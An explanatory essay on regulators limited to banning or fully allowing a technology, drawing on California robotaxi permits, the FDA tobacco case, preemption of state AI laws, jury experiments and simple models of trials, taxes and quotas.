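# Ban or Allow: How the Lack of Middle Options Shapes the Regulation of Emerging AI

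## What ban-or-allow regulation is and how governments end up with it

Until April 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to driverless taxi companies, could only suspend or revoke the permit of a company that broke its rules. It could not order the company to run fewer cars, keep shorter hours or stay out of part of a city, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

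A regulator in that position is close to a ban-or-allow choice, in which a government can only prohibit an activity or permit it without conditions. Most regulators also have graduated instruments between these two, such as disclosure duties, permit conditions, caps, fees, fines, liability and partial suspensions. The option set is the full list of actions that a regulator may lawfully and practically take. Each action has a place on a scale of stringency from 0 (allow) to 1 (ban), and the option set in a ban-or-allow choice contains only 0 and 1.

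Governments have lacked options between a ban and unrestricted permission when regulating toxic chemicals, gas drilling, drones, e-scooters, data centers and, in 2025 and 2026, artificial intelligence. But a government may also ban something because voters want it to, allow it because an industry lobbied for permission, or do either because a court forced it to. The lack of middle options explains a decision only if the same regulator would have acted differently with more options.

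### The ladder of instruments

The practice of ranking government measures by how far they intrude comes largely from public health. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that advises on ethics in medicine and biology, set out an "intervention ladder" in its 2007 report *Public health ethical issues*. At the bottom, the government does nothing or only monitors. Higher up, it runs campaigns to get people to walk more, taxes cigarettes or charges drivers for entering a city center. At the top, it isolates infectious patients by force. Measures higher on the ladder need stronger justification.

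That ladder concerns the habits of individuals. For companies and their technologies the rungs look somewhat different, though each has a familiar counterpart.

| Instrument | What the government does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Makes the seller publish facts | The ingredient list on a food packet |
| Fee or tax | Raises the price of the activity | A cigarette tax |
| Liability | Lets injured people claim damages | A dog owner pays for a bite |
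| Fine | Charges money for a violation | A speeding ticket |
| Corrective order | Tells the operator to fix a specified fault while the rest continues | An inspector makes a restaurant repair its refrigerator |
| Permit condition | Allows the activity on stated terms | A driver's license valid only with glasses |
| Cap | Limits the quantity | A limit on inner-city parking spaces |
| Trial (pilot, sandbox) | Allows the activity at small scale, in one place or for a short time, to gather evidence | A street closes to cars for one summer |
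| Partial suspension | Stops one part of the activity | A bar stays open but loses its right to serve alcohol for a month |
| Prohibition | Stops all of it | The ban on lead in household paint |

The order is only rough. A tax can be high enough to kill a trade, and a permit can carry conditions that nobody can meet. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics conceded in its 2022 pandemic guidance, *Responding to public health threats*, that measures meant to restrict choice might in practice remove it. It also expected the most effective policy to combine several rungs. So there are many middle options, and a regulator can lose some of them without losing all.

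Under the usual test of proportionality, the council considers whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure is likely to work, and whether it is the least intrusive and costly way to achieve the aim. Without middle options, a ban may be the only means available, so it meets the last requirement automatically. The council then has to decide only whether the aim justifies a ban, which is a much cruder question.

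American federal agencies are required to consider options between banning and allowing an activity. Executive Order 12866 tells each agency to assess alternatives to direct regulation, including user fees, marketable permits and information for the public. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to regulatory analysis, went further. According to the Mercatus Center's 2012 summary, *Regulatory Alternatives*, the circular directed agencies to analyze even options outside their current legal authority when those options best fitted the order's principles. An agency could therefore conclude that a fee would work better than a ban, report this to the president and Congress, and still have no power to charge the fee.

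### Rules and sanctions

Governments choose a rule, which determines whether people may use a technology and on what terms, and separately choose a sanction for anyone who breaks those terms. Either choice can shrink to two options.

California's rules for robotaxis were detailed, but its response to a violation was all or nothing. Under its 2018 regulations, companies needed trained test drivers, defenses against cyberattack and a plan for dealing with the police, and they held different permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and carrying paying passengers.

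In *Civil Money Penalties as a Sanction* (1972), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, reported that administrators were already frustrated at having to make harsh "all-or-nothing decisions", such as whether to revoke a license, that sometimes hurt innocent third parties. It recommended civil fines, which carry no criminal conviction, as a supplement to the heavier powers.

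If a law lacks intermediate sanctions, a legislature can fix that by adding a schedule of fines, without changing the underlying rule. But fines don't help when the rule itself can only ban or allow, because it has no intermediate terms for anyone to violate.

### Statutes that grant only an extreme power

Cigarettes are a clear American example of ban-or-allow regulation. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to restrict them without banning them. It prohibited sales to anyone under 18, made shops check the photo identification of buyers under 27, confined vending machines to adult-only places and limited most print advertising to black-and-white text. Tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* that the agency had no authority over tobacco products as companies customarily sold them. The LSU Law Center's *Reading a case closely*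 includes the text of the opinion and questions for students.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, reasoned from the FDA's own findings. The agency had found tobacco unsafe and attributed more than 400,000 deaths a year to it. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device that endangers health when people use it as directed is "misbranded", and nobody may sell a misbranded device across state lines. The agency cannot choose a milder remedy. The Act's system of risk classes would also have kept cigarettes off the market. The FDA would have had to put them in Class III, where a product needs approval before sale, and it could not approve a product without reasonable assurance of its safety.

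So if the FDA had jurisdiction over cigarettes, it would have to ban them. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965, all on the premise that sales would continue. Because the FDA could neither ban cigarettes nor regulate them more lightly, the majority concluded that Congress had never meant the Act to cover cigarettes.

The FDA had anticipated this problem and argued that a ban would itself be dangerous, because millions of addicted smokers would go into withdrawal and a black market might sell them something worse. It concluded that restricted sale was the safe course. O'Connor answered that the Act concerned a product's benefits and harms to its user, not a comparison of the health effects of different government actions. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer called it "perverse" to read the Act as forcing the agency to ban dangerous products, and pointed to the highly toxic drugs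 that doctors use against cancer. The majority replied that those drugs do some patients more good than harm, which nobody could show for cigarettes.

The lack of a middle option was only one reason for the Court's decision. The Court also relied on the FDA's repeated earlier statements that it lacked jurisdiction, and on Congress's rejection of bills that would have granted it. Cigarettes were already subject to some rules, since Congress had required health warnings and barred broadcast advertising. Still, the ban that the Act would have compelled was a large part of the argument against letting the FDA regulate cigarettes at all. Congress created a middle option only in 2009, when it passed a separate tobacco law that gave the agency intermediate powers but left any ban on all cigarettes to Congress.

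A regulator can sometimes close such a gap itself. California's limit was in the DMV's own regulations, and the department rewrote them, though the process took from the first draft in August 2024 to April 2026. The wait may be longer when only Congress can act. In late September 2026, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

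A regulator may also have a legal power between banning and allowing but lack the staff or expertise to use it. In 1972 the average civil penalty case involved less than $1,000, and it often took substantial time and specialist knowledge to litigate. Agencies settled well over 90 percent of these cases. Several administrators warned ACUS that some of the worst offenders refused to settle, could not feasibly be brought to trial and so paid nothing. Most of those penalties had to go through a federal court, which made them unusually slow, so the figures don't show how hard it is for an agency to impose a fine today. But they do show how a legal power can be impractical to use. A lack of information can have the same effect. Before 2026 the DMV learned of robotaxis stranded in traffic from social media and news reports, which gave it a poor basis for deciding how many cars a city could handle.

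### Higher governments that remove the middle

The United States divides the power to regulate among federal, state and local governments. Congress writes federal statutes, and federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. States do not need authority from Congress to legislate for health and safety. Cities and counties have the powers that their state gives them.

Most of these layers regulate robotaxis in San Francisco. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects crash reports and oversees recalls. The state DMV issues permits to drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission approves commercial passenger service. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority objected to citywide commercial service by Waymo, the largest operator, because driverless cars had been blocking streets for anywhere from minutes to hours. The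 authority could only write to the commission and ask it to refuse approval.

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. Federal preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Congress can preempt state law expressly, in the words of a statute, or by implication (Adkins and Pepper, 2023, *Federal Preemption*). Duke University (2022) lists three forms of implied preemption: Congress may have meant to regulate the whole field, a company may be unable to obey both laws, or the state law may undermine the federal goal. A savings clause in a preempting law lists which lower-level laws survive.

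Floor preemption sets a minimum standard but lets lower governments be stricter. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, California and Connecticut adopted stricter air quality standards than the federal ones, while the federal standards overrode looser ones in other states, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption*.

Ceiling preemption sets a maximum standard that lower governments may not exceed. A state could in theory be laxer, but this would change little, since companies must obey the federal standard anyway. For this reason, the legal scholar William Buzbee argues in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) for the label "unitary federal choice". Supporters of ceilings want a single federal choice because manufacturers can then plan around one rule. Buzbee worries that one decision by one institution may be poor or out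 of date, with nobody left to correct it. As of 2009, ceilings were far less common than floors (Buzbee, 2009).

A ceiling at 0.3 on the stringency scale prevents a state from regulating more strictly than that. Which powers the state keeps then depends on the savings clause, which may preserve a different kind of power. According to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, the White House has asked Congress to override state AI laws but leave alone the zoning laws that determine where AI infrastructure goes. Under such a law, a state might be unable to set conditions on an AI model but still be able to refuse permission for a data center.

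### Votes with two answers

A yes-or-no vote can rule out middle options even when the law allows them. Voters can only accept or reject a ballot measure, and legislators face the same choice in a floor vote once debate has closed. On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike from a budget bill a provision that would have blocked states from regulating AI for ten years. In that vote, senators could only strike the provision or keep it, not choose a shorter or narrower freeze. It is therefore hard to tell from the count how many of the 99 opposed any federal override and how many would have accepted a milder one.

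This constraint is looser than a statutory one because whoever drafts a ballot question or an amendment can include a cap, a fee or an expiry date. The people voting can then only accept or reject the text.

The provision the Senate struck was called a "moratorium", a word with two nearly opposite uses. A moratorium on state AI laws is a federal freeze that stops states from making or enforcing AI rules, so it restricts regulators rather than the technology. The struck provision, Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, was of this kind, and Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, interprets its defeat as a clear rejection of federal efforts to impose one. A building moratorium is a temporary state or local halt to permits for a kind of project, such as data centers. It restricts the technology while regulators remain free to write rules. A frontier developer, a company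 that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, could welcome the federal freeze and fear the local one.

### Bans or laxity

There are two opposite predictions about what governments do when they cannot allow an activity under conditions. One is that they lean toward bans, because regulators who would have accepted the activity with conditions find it too dangerous to allow without them. The other is that they lean toward laxity, because regulators who would have imposed the same conditions find that a ban would eliminate too many jobs or cut off a service people rely on, so the activity continues as before.

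California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has responded to robotaxi problems both harshly and leniently. In October 2021, a Pony.AI test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV swiftly revoked the company's permit. Federal investigators later traced the crash to a rare software error, which the company had fixed at once, and saw no need to take the affected cars off the road permanently. A corrective order might have been enough. In August 2023, after cars from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise had frozen at intersections and obstructed emergency crews, the DMV was reluctant to stop the service and persuaded the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. This was lenient in a way, but it was also a middle option, which the DMV obtained by bargaining, without formal power to order it.

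Cases like these cannot settle the matter, because a strict regulator and a timid one would produce the same pair of stories whatever powers they had. A better comparison looks at one regulator before and after its powers changed. Since April 2026, the California DMV has been able to restrict fleet size, location, speed and operation in bad weather, according to its announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That November, after Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones, the DMV declared them an imminent hazard and ordered them off the state's freeways, as Price (2026) reported in *California DMV boots Waymo robotaxis off state freeways after string of incidents*. Under the old rules, its formal choice would have been between acting against the whole permit and doing nothing. The new powers may not be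 the whole explanation, though. By September 2025 Waymo was already carrying more than a million passengers a month in California, which gave the DMV a strong reason to keep most of the service running whatever its powers.

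## How a two-option choice changes what regulators decide

The regulator's initial preferences largely determine whether a lack of middle options leads to a ban or to lax regulation. A small model can illustrate this, though nobody can measure a real agency's preferences as precisely as the model assumes.

### A threshold instead of a scale

Suppose a regulator has studied an activity and estimates that the ideal stringency of its regulation is m, on a scale from 0 (allow) to 1 (ban). Suppose also that a rule's harm is the square of its distance from the ideal, so a miss of 0.4 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.2. If m is the average of the values the regulator thinks possible, its uncertainty adds the same amount to every rule's expected harm and doesn't change which rule is best.

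With a full set of options, the regulator picks its ideal level of restriction, m, on a scale from 0 (allow) to 1 (ban). If it can only allow or ban, its loss is m² from allowing and (1 − m)² from banning, so it bans only if m is above 1/2. If m is 0.3, for example, the loss is 0.09 from allowing and 0.49 from banning.

The extra loss from having no middle option is the smaller of m² and (1 − m)². It is largest, at 1/4, when m is 1/2 and a moderate rule would have fitted best. It is zero at both ends of the scale, where the regulator would have chosen an extreme anyway, as many would for lead in household paint.

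If many towns each decide for themselves, and their ideals run evenly from 0.2 to 0.6, only the 25 percent with ideals above 0.5 choose a ban. Average stringency is then 0.25, although the average ideal is 0.40. If the ideals run from 0.4 to 0.8 instead, 75 percent ban, and average stringency is 0.75 against an average ideal of 0.60. Towns end up with rules more extreme than their ideals, in whichever direction they already leaned. Towns with nearly equal ideals can also end up with opposite rules, since a town at 0.49 allows everything and a town at 0.51 allows nothing.

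Local choice is worth less when towns can only ban or allow. A single rule of 0.40 for all the lenient towns would fit few of them exactly, but their average loss would be only 0.013. If each town instead chose between banning and allowing, the loss would be 0.148, about eleven times as much.

However, the exaggeration depends on how the ideals are distributed. If 60 percent of towns have an ideal of 0.45 and the other 40 percent have an ideal of 0.9, the average ideal is a fairly strict 0.63, yet only 40 percent ban. So average opinion alone isn't enough to predict the effect of a ban-or-allow choice, which depends on how many decision-makers are on each side of the threshold.

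### Mock juries with and without a middle verdict

Experimenters cannot take powers away from agencies at random, but psychologists have done something similar with mock jurors. They started from a trial that followed the 1967 Detroit riots. Ronald August, a white policeman, had shot Auburey Pollard, a 19-year-old Black man, at the Algiers Motel. Judge William Beer told the jurors to either acquit August or convict him of first-degree murder, with no option of second-degree murder or manslaughter. Both the prosecution and the defense objected. The jury acquitted August in February 1970.

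*Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim* (Kaplan and Simon, 1972) describes an experiment that the psychologist Neil Vidmar modeled on this trial. When mock jurors had only the judge's two options, 54 percent acquitted and 46 percent convicted of first-degree murder. When other jurors could also choose either of the two lesser charges, 8 percent acquitted, 8 percent convicted of first-degree murder, and 84 percent convicted on a lesser charge. Removing the middle options increased both acquittals and first-degree murder convictions, even though the evidence was the same.

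Kaplan and Simon then ran their own test with 307 white students, who read about a fatal traffic accident. About 76 percent acquitted when first-degree murder was the only guilty verdict available, compared with about 44 percent when they could also choose lesser charges. Without the lesser charges, convictions for first-degree murder also rose, from almost none to about a quarter. Most of the students displaced from the lesser charges moved to acquittal, as the model predicts for people whose ideal is well below the top of the scale. When the evidence against the driver was weak, the range of verdicts made no significant difference to acquittals, because nearly everyone acquitted either way. When it was strong, nine of 21 students with two options acquitted, compared with one of 15 with the full range.

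The participants were small groups of students who judged a short story and didn't deliberate together. But because they were randomly assigned and only the options offered differed, the experiment rules out other explanations that complicate every real case, such as public opinion, money and law.

The US Supreme Court has worried that the same mechanism can lead to harsher decisions. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) cites *Beck v. Alabama* (1980), in which the Court considered a defendant who was clearly guilty of a violent crime but perhaps not of the capital crime. The Court reasoned that jurors are more likely to wrongly convict such a person of the capital crime when they have no lesser charge to choose.

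### Unequal blame

So far, a rule that is too lax has counted the same as one that is too strict by the same distance. Regulators may have reason to give the lax error more weight, because a disaster under a lax rule brings hearings and headlines. Suppose they weight it w times as much. The loss from allowing is then w × m², while the loss from banning is still (1 − m)². The regulator bans when the first is larger, and taking square roots gives the condition m > 1/(1 + √w).

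For w = 4, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Among towns with ideals from 0.2 to 0.6, the share that ban rises from 25 to 67 percent, so most of these towns now ban even though the group leans lenient. The threshold depends on the squared loss. If harm grew in proportion to the distance, w = 4 would lower the threshold to 1/5.

Blame has far less effect on a regulator with a full range of options. If it knows the ideal rule, m, it picks that rule and there is no error to blame it for. If it is unsure, it makes the rule slightly stricter. A regulator with only two options has to be either too lenient or too strict, so a modest change in blame can move it from permission to prohibition.

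Drug approval is a good place to look for unequal blame, because each application ends in a yes or a no and the FDA can err either way. It may approve a drug that doesn't work or does harm (a Type I error) or reject a good one (a Type II error). *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from the free-market group FEE, argues that bad approvals draw more blame because some of their victims can be identified and newspapers write about them, while people who die because a drug wasn't approved are in "an invisible graveyard".

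Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to measure the imbalance. Drug trials by convention accept a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They used data on the burden of disease in the United States to estimate the harm from each kind of error, including harm to patients during the trial, and looked for the trial design with the least expected harm. The best threshold was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, which few patients survive, 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver, and 8.1 percent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 percent, which makes the usual standard too permissive for that disease.

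The prostate result doesn't fit the idea that fear of blame makes the FDA too strict everywhere. A standard that ignores the severity of the disease will be too strict for some illnesses and too loose for others. Habit may explain this standard as well as blame does, since Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the conventional numbers to quality control in manufacturing. The habit is changing slowly. According to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), the FDA's recent draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which formally combine new data with earlier information, still requires limiting false approvals when the analysis starts without earlier information.

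More direct evidence is limited. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, searched for studies published from 1990 to 2025 and found only 15, eight of them from two research programs. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who led one of those programs, concluded that the FDA's concern for its reputation makes it cautious, especially when approving a harmful drug would severely damage that reputation. But Carpenter also found that reviews went faster when the media covered a disease or its patients had wealthy advocacy groups. Patients with AIDS, for instance, could draw attention to the harm caused by delay. Organized people can therefore change the weight w within the same agency.

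Comparisons between the FDA and its outside advisers are mixed too. In meetings from 2010 to 2015, when the agency disagreed with its advisory committees, it had usually refused a drug they supported. A later study, covering 2010 to 2021, found that the agency approved drugs more often than the committees recommended, particularly after negative votes.

Congress has heard complaints about both errors. In 1974, John Nestor and other FDA reviewers complained at a hearing about pressure to approve drugs they considered unproven or even unsafe, according to an FDA oral history. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* later reported to a House subcommittee that approval took 20 months on average, that the FDA accounted for 17 of those months, and that foreign countries had approved some important drugs sooner.

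The economist Sam Peltzman tried to count the less visible losses. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that new drugs work. The Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act* reports his estimate that this cut the number of new drugs each year by about 60 percent. The commentary *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* adds his finding that safety had not measurably improved. Both sources argue for looser rules, and the drop is not entirely a loss if some of the missing drugs would not have worked.

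These findings concern an agency that must approve a drug before anyone may sell it. Banning a service that already has a million riders harms people who know they are affected and can call their representatives, while no one yet knows who would be hurt in a future accident, so w may well be below 1. At w = 1/4 the threshold rises to 2/3, and only a third of the stricter towns, with ideals from 0.4 to 0.8, would ban the service.

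### Who drafts the offer, and what happens if it fails

On a ballot, one person writes the proposal and others accept or reject it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed this arrangement for local public spending, such as school budgets. They assumed that an official, whom they called the agenda setter, wants the largest possible budget and alone decides what goes on the ballot. If voters reject the proposal, spending reverts to a default fixed by law. Voters therefore compare the proposal with the default, not with the budget they would like.

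Suppose a rule's stringency is measured from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (a full ban). The law says nothing about a new technology, so the default is 0, and the voter whose support decides the outcome prefers 0.4. This voter accepts any proposal closer to 0.4 than the default is, up to a limit of 0.8. A full ban is 0.6 away and fails. A drafter who wants the strictest rule will therefore propose 0.8, twice what the voter wanted, and win. If the deciding voter instead prefers 0.55, a full ban passes because it is 0.45 away and the default is 0.55 away.

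The default can also be a ban, as it is for new drugs and for robotaxis without a permit. The table compares a drafter who can propose any rule with one who can propose only a ban or unrestricted permission. An indifferent voter votes yes, as Romer and Rosenthal assume.

| Default if the proposal fails | Drafter wants | Deciding voter's ideal | Result if the drafter can propose anything | Result with only ban or allow |
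|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow (0) | A ban | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Allow (0) | A ban | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| Ban (1) | Free permission | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban (1) | Free permission | 0.55 | 0.1 | 1 |

When the drafter can propose anything, a voter whose ideal is 0.4 ends up with 0.8 or 0, depending on the default and on who the drafter is. With only two options, the result depends only on the voter. But this voter ends up equally far from the ideal under both procedures, as does a voter whose ideal is 0.55. A middle option doesn't help the voter if a drafter with extreme aims decides where in the middle it lies.

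Even when a ballot would have only two options, a drafter who likes the default can choose not to hold a vote. That may happen with e-scooters, which Parisians voted on in 2023, or with a data center. Drafters can also propose an extreme rule, hoping it will fail.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the worse the default is for the voter, the more the drafter can get. Moving the default from 0 to 0.3 lowers the highest proposal the voter at 0.4 will accept from 0.8 to 0.5. They warned that "sunset" laws, under which a program's funding falls to zero unless Congress renews it, could increase the budgets of agencies that Congress would never let close. They also saw a natural test in Oregon, where each school district's default budget depended on what it had spent in 1916, and many districts had a default of zero. The model predicted higher spending in those districts than in comparable ones with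 higher defaults. In 1978 they were still developing the statistical test.

Drafters rarely know exactly what the deciding voter wants. Suppose a drafter who prefers stricter rules knows only that the voter's ideal lies between 0.2 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 (allow) to 1 (ban), with every value equally likely. A ban would pass one time in four, for an average stringency of 0.25. The drafter's best proposal is 0.6, which would pass three times in four, for an average of 0.45. Even an advocate of strict rules therefore has a reason to propose a middle option.

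Kartik and colleagues analyzed the general case, in which the drafter may offer a menu of options. When the other side is more likely to prefer low stringency than high, a veto is a serious danger, so the drafter does best to let the other side choose anything between the default and the drafter's own ideal. When the other side is more likely to prefer high stringency, and the drafter cares only about average stringency, the drafter does best to offer only its own ideal. A drafter may therefore leave out the middle options because a ban already looks likely to pass, in which case public opinion has caused both the ban and the missing middle.

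### Where the model fails

The model puts all rules on one line, but real rules vary in several ways at once. One city official may want a few fast scooters and another may want many slow ones, though both would call their position moderate. A regulator can also create a middle option by combining separate decisions. A city that can only ban or allow scooters in each of ten equal districts can close four of them, which puts its overall policy at 0.4 on the line. If the districts are interchangeable, the largest possible extra loss falls from 1/4 to 1/400. An agency that can only ban or allow at each site, or for each permit, may therefore still be able to set intermediate policies if it makes hundreds of such decisions.

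A rejected proposal does not always end the matter. In 2007 Congress passed a war funding bill that set a deadline of April 2008 for American troops to leave Iraq. President George W. Bush vetoed it, and Congress, which lacked the votes to override him, replaced the deadline with vague metrics. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended their model to uncertain turnout and to a series of elections. Legislators can also offer amendments and vote strategically, for instance by backing an option they dislike to block a worse one. Theorists had argued that such voting greatly reduces a drafter's power, but *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* finds that much of this power remains under the kinds of agenda that Congress uses.

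Informal deals can provide a middle option that the law lacks, as when the California DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. In the model, however, such deals favor the company. On a scale from 0 (allow) to 1 (ban), a regulator with an ideal of 0.55 would ban if it had to choose, so it can credibly threaten a ban. But it prefers anything above 0.1 to a ban, so a company that knows this can keep its permit by offering conditions only slightly stricter than 0.1. A regulator with an ideal of 0.45 can't credibly threaten a ban, because everyone knows it would rather allow the activity. Real regulators can do better by building a reputation for toughness or by making the company unsure of what they will do.

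The most serious objection is that a regulator's estimate of the ideal can change, and the regulator may study the problem harder when it has no middle option. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) gives an example with three possible states of the world. The best action is one extreme in the first state, the middle in the second and the other extreme in the third. Each extreme state has a probability of 3/8, and the middle state has a probability of 1/4. An action one step from the best causes a loss of 4, and an action two steps away causes a loss of 16, which is the squared loss again on a larger scale. An expert chooses the action, and both the expert and the person who hired them bear the full loss.

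With all three actions available, an expert who doesn't investigate picks the middle one and loses 3 on average. Investigating reveals the state and removes that loss, so the expert will investigate if the effort is equivalent to a loss of up to 3. Without the middle action, the expert loses 7 on average by guessing and only 1 by making an informed choice, so the expert will accept an effort of up to 6. If the effort is between 3 and 4, the two people together are better off without the middle action, even though they agree about which action is best in every state. Szalay applies the idea to judges, who must acquit or convict, and to competition authorities, which must sometimes declare a merger harmful or harmless and so think harder before deciding.

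Removing the middle option helps only when an investigation costs between 3 and 4. Below 3 the expert would have investigated anyway, and above 4 the loss of the middle option outweighs the gain in knowledge. The employer in Szalay's model knows what an investigation costs and removes the middle option on purpose. A court or preempting statute that removes it for other reasons would help only if the cost happened to fall in that range. The model also covers only what the expert can learn before deciding, but much of the evidence on a new technology comes from its use, which a ban prevents.

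## What regulators learn when they can only ban or allow

A regulator who bans a safe technology by mistake may never find out, because the ban prevents the use that would have produced the evidence. Allowing the technology without restrictions produces that evidence quickly but exposes everyone to any harm it causes. A trial produces some of the evidence with less risk.

### A trial over ten periods

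Suppose a technology could be used for ten periods. There is a 70 percent chance that it is safe and worth 1 in each period. There is a 30 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case using it at full scale causes a single loss of 30 in the first period, and the regulator then stops it. Nobody can tell whether it is safe without using it.

Suppose a new technology is safe with probability 0.7 and harmful with probability 0.3. Allowing it without restrictions gains 10 over ten periods if it is safe and loses 30 if it is harmful, for an average of 7 − 9 = −2. A ban is worth 0, so a regulator with only these two options bans it. If the regulator could instead allow the technology at one tenth of full scale for one period, it could then release the technology if it is safe or stop it if it is harmful. A safe technology would gain 0.1 during the trial and 9 over the remaining nine periods,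 while a harmful one would lose 3. The average is 0.7 × 9.1 − 0.3 × 3 = 5.47, which is most of the 7 that a regulator could get by knowing from the start whether the technology was safe.

The ban can also outlast the reasons for it. Over twenty periods, allowing the technology would be worth 14 − 9 = 5, so a regulator looking that far ahead would allow it. A regulator who reviews the ban every period and counts only the next period compares a gain of 0.7 with an expected loss of 9 and renews the ban. Because the ban produces no evidence, every later review starts from the same 70 percent.

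How much a trial adds depends on the kind of harm.

| If the technology is harmful, it causes | Ban | Unrestricted permission | Trial at one tenth scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of 3 a period until the regulator stops it | 0 | 6.10 | 6.28 |
| A loss of 30 at once, in proportion to scale | 0 | −2.00 | 5.47 |
| A loss of 30 at once, at any scale | 0 | −2.00 | −2.63 |

When harm builds up slowly, a regulator who can stop the technology hardly needs a trial. When harm comes all at once but is smaller at a smaller scale, the loss from not having a trial is 5.47. When harm is just as large at a small scale, a trial is the worst of the three options and a ban is the best. Injuries from e-scooters probably grow with the number of scooters, which is one reason cities run pilots. A dangerous virus that escapes from a small laboratory, however, can spread as far as one from a large laboratory.

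A trial must also reveal the harm. When the regulator approves every technology that shows no harm in its trial, the trial is better than a ban only if it exposes at least about a third of harmful technologies. Small trials often miss rare harms. An injury that affects one user in 10,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing among 1,000 users.

This example assumed that stopping cost nothing. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities that are costly to stop, such as mergers, where information about the harm arrives only after the companies have combined. It works out when a regulator should commit in advance not to reconsider. In our example, if stopping the technology at full scale cost another 10, the value of unrestricted permission would fall from −2 to −5. Stopping the trial would cost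 a tenth as much, so its value would fall only from 5.47 to 5.17.

### Taxes and quotas

Economists' usual remedy for harm to third parties is a tax equal to the harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) conclude in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that such a tax is not enough when developers have different beliefs about the risk and the regulator cannot observe them.

In the ten-period example, suppose a developer keeps all the gains and pays for all the harm. If it puts the chance of harm at 1 percent, it expects 9.60 from immediate release and 8.98 from starting with a trial, so it skips the trial. The regulator would have to charge it more than 99 for a harm of 30 before it would run one. But at that charge, a developer who puts the chance of harm at 50 percent would drop the project, although by its own estimate a trial would be worth 3.05 to society. No single charge would therefore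 get both developers to run a trial. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a sandbox trial, and then use the evidence to release or withdraw the system. In their model, this achieves the best possible outcome.

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) assume that the regulator knows even less. A developer pushes a technology through successive levels, such as larger AI models or a wider rollout, and may privately learn whether it is beneficial or harmful. The developer can stop at any level but cannot go back, since nobody can unlearn how to build something. Developer and regulator start with the same belief, but at any given belief the developer wants to go further than the regulator does, for instance because other people bear part of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how fast,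 or whether it will learn anything, so it looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result across all these possibilities.

The regulator's solution is to charge a fixed tax for taking part and set a hard quota that the developer may not exceed. The regulator sets the quota at the level that maximizes the two parties' combined expected benefit, given their starting belief. The tax equals the developer's expected gain from going all the way to the quota without learning anything.

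Below the quota, going one level further costs the developer no extra tax, so it stops early only when it has received bad news. The regulator is more cautious than the developer, so it would then want to stop too. At the quota, the developer stops however good its private news is. The regulator's worst case is therefore a developer who learns nothing and goes up to the quota, and the regulator chose the quota for that case. No other rule can guarantee the regulator a better outcome, because the developer might learn nothing under any rule.

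A ban is a quota of zero, and unrestricted permission sets no quota. A regulator who can only ban or allow cannot choose the best policy if the best quota is somewhere in between.

A tax on each further level does worse because it doesn't cap the damage. Suppose the developer gains 1 per level if the technology is safe and loses 1 per level if it is harmful. If it is harmful, the rest of society also loses one tenth of the square of the level. A developer who is 51 percent sure of safety expects to gain 0.02 from every further level and never stops. The expected result for society is −4.7 at level 10 and −488 at level 100. A tax of 0.1 per level raises the confidence the developer needs from 50 to 55 percent, but a developer who is 56 percent sure still never stops. At level 100, the tax has raised 10, while the rest of society's expected loss is 440.

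This weak optimism is especially likely when harm is rare and extreme, because each level without a disaster makes the developer a little more confident. A tax that rises steeply enough would also stop the developer, and a quota is the limiting case of such a tax. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1974 that, in general, a limit on quantity is safer than a price when harm rises steeply with quantity.

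The quota's drawback is that a developer with strong private evidence has to stop at the same level as one with weak evidence, because the regulator cannot tell them apart. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore extend the result to a regulator who also learns. The best quota then rises or falls only with the regulator's own belief, so the developer's assurances alone should not change it. If the regulator has no expertise, its belief never changes and the quota stays the same.

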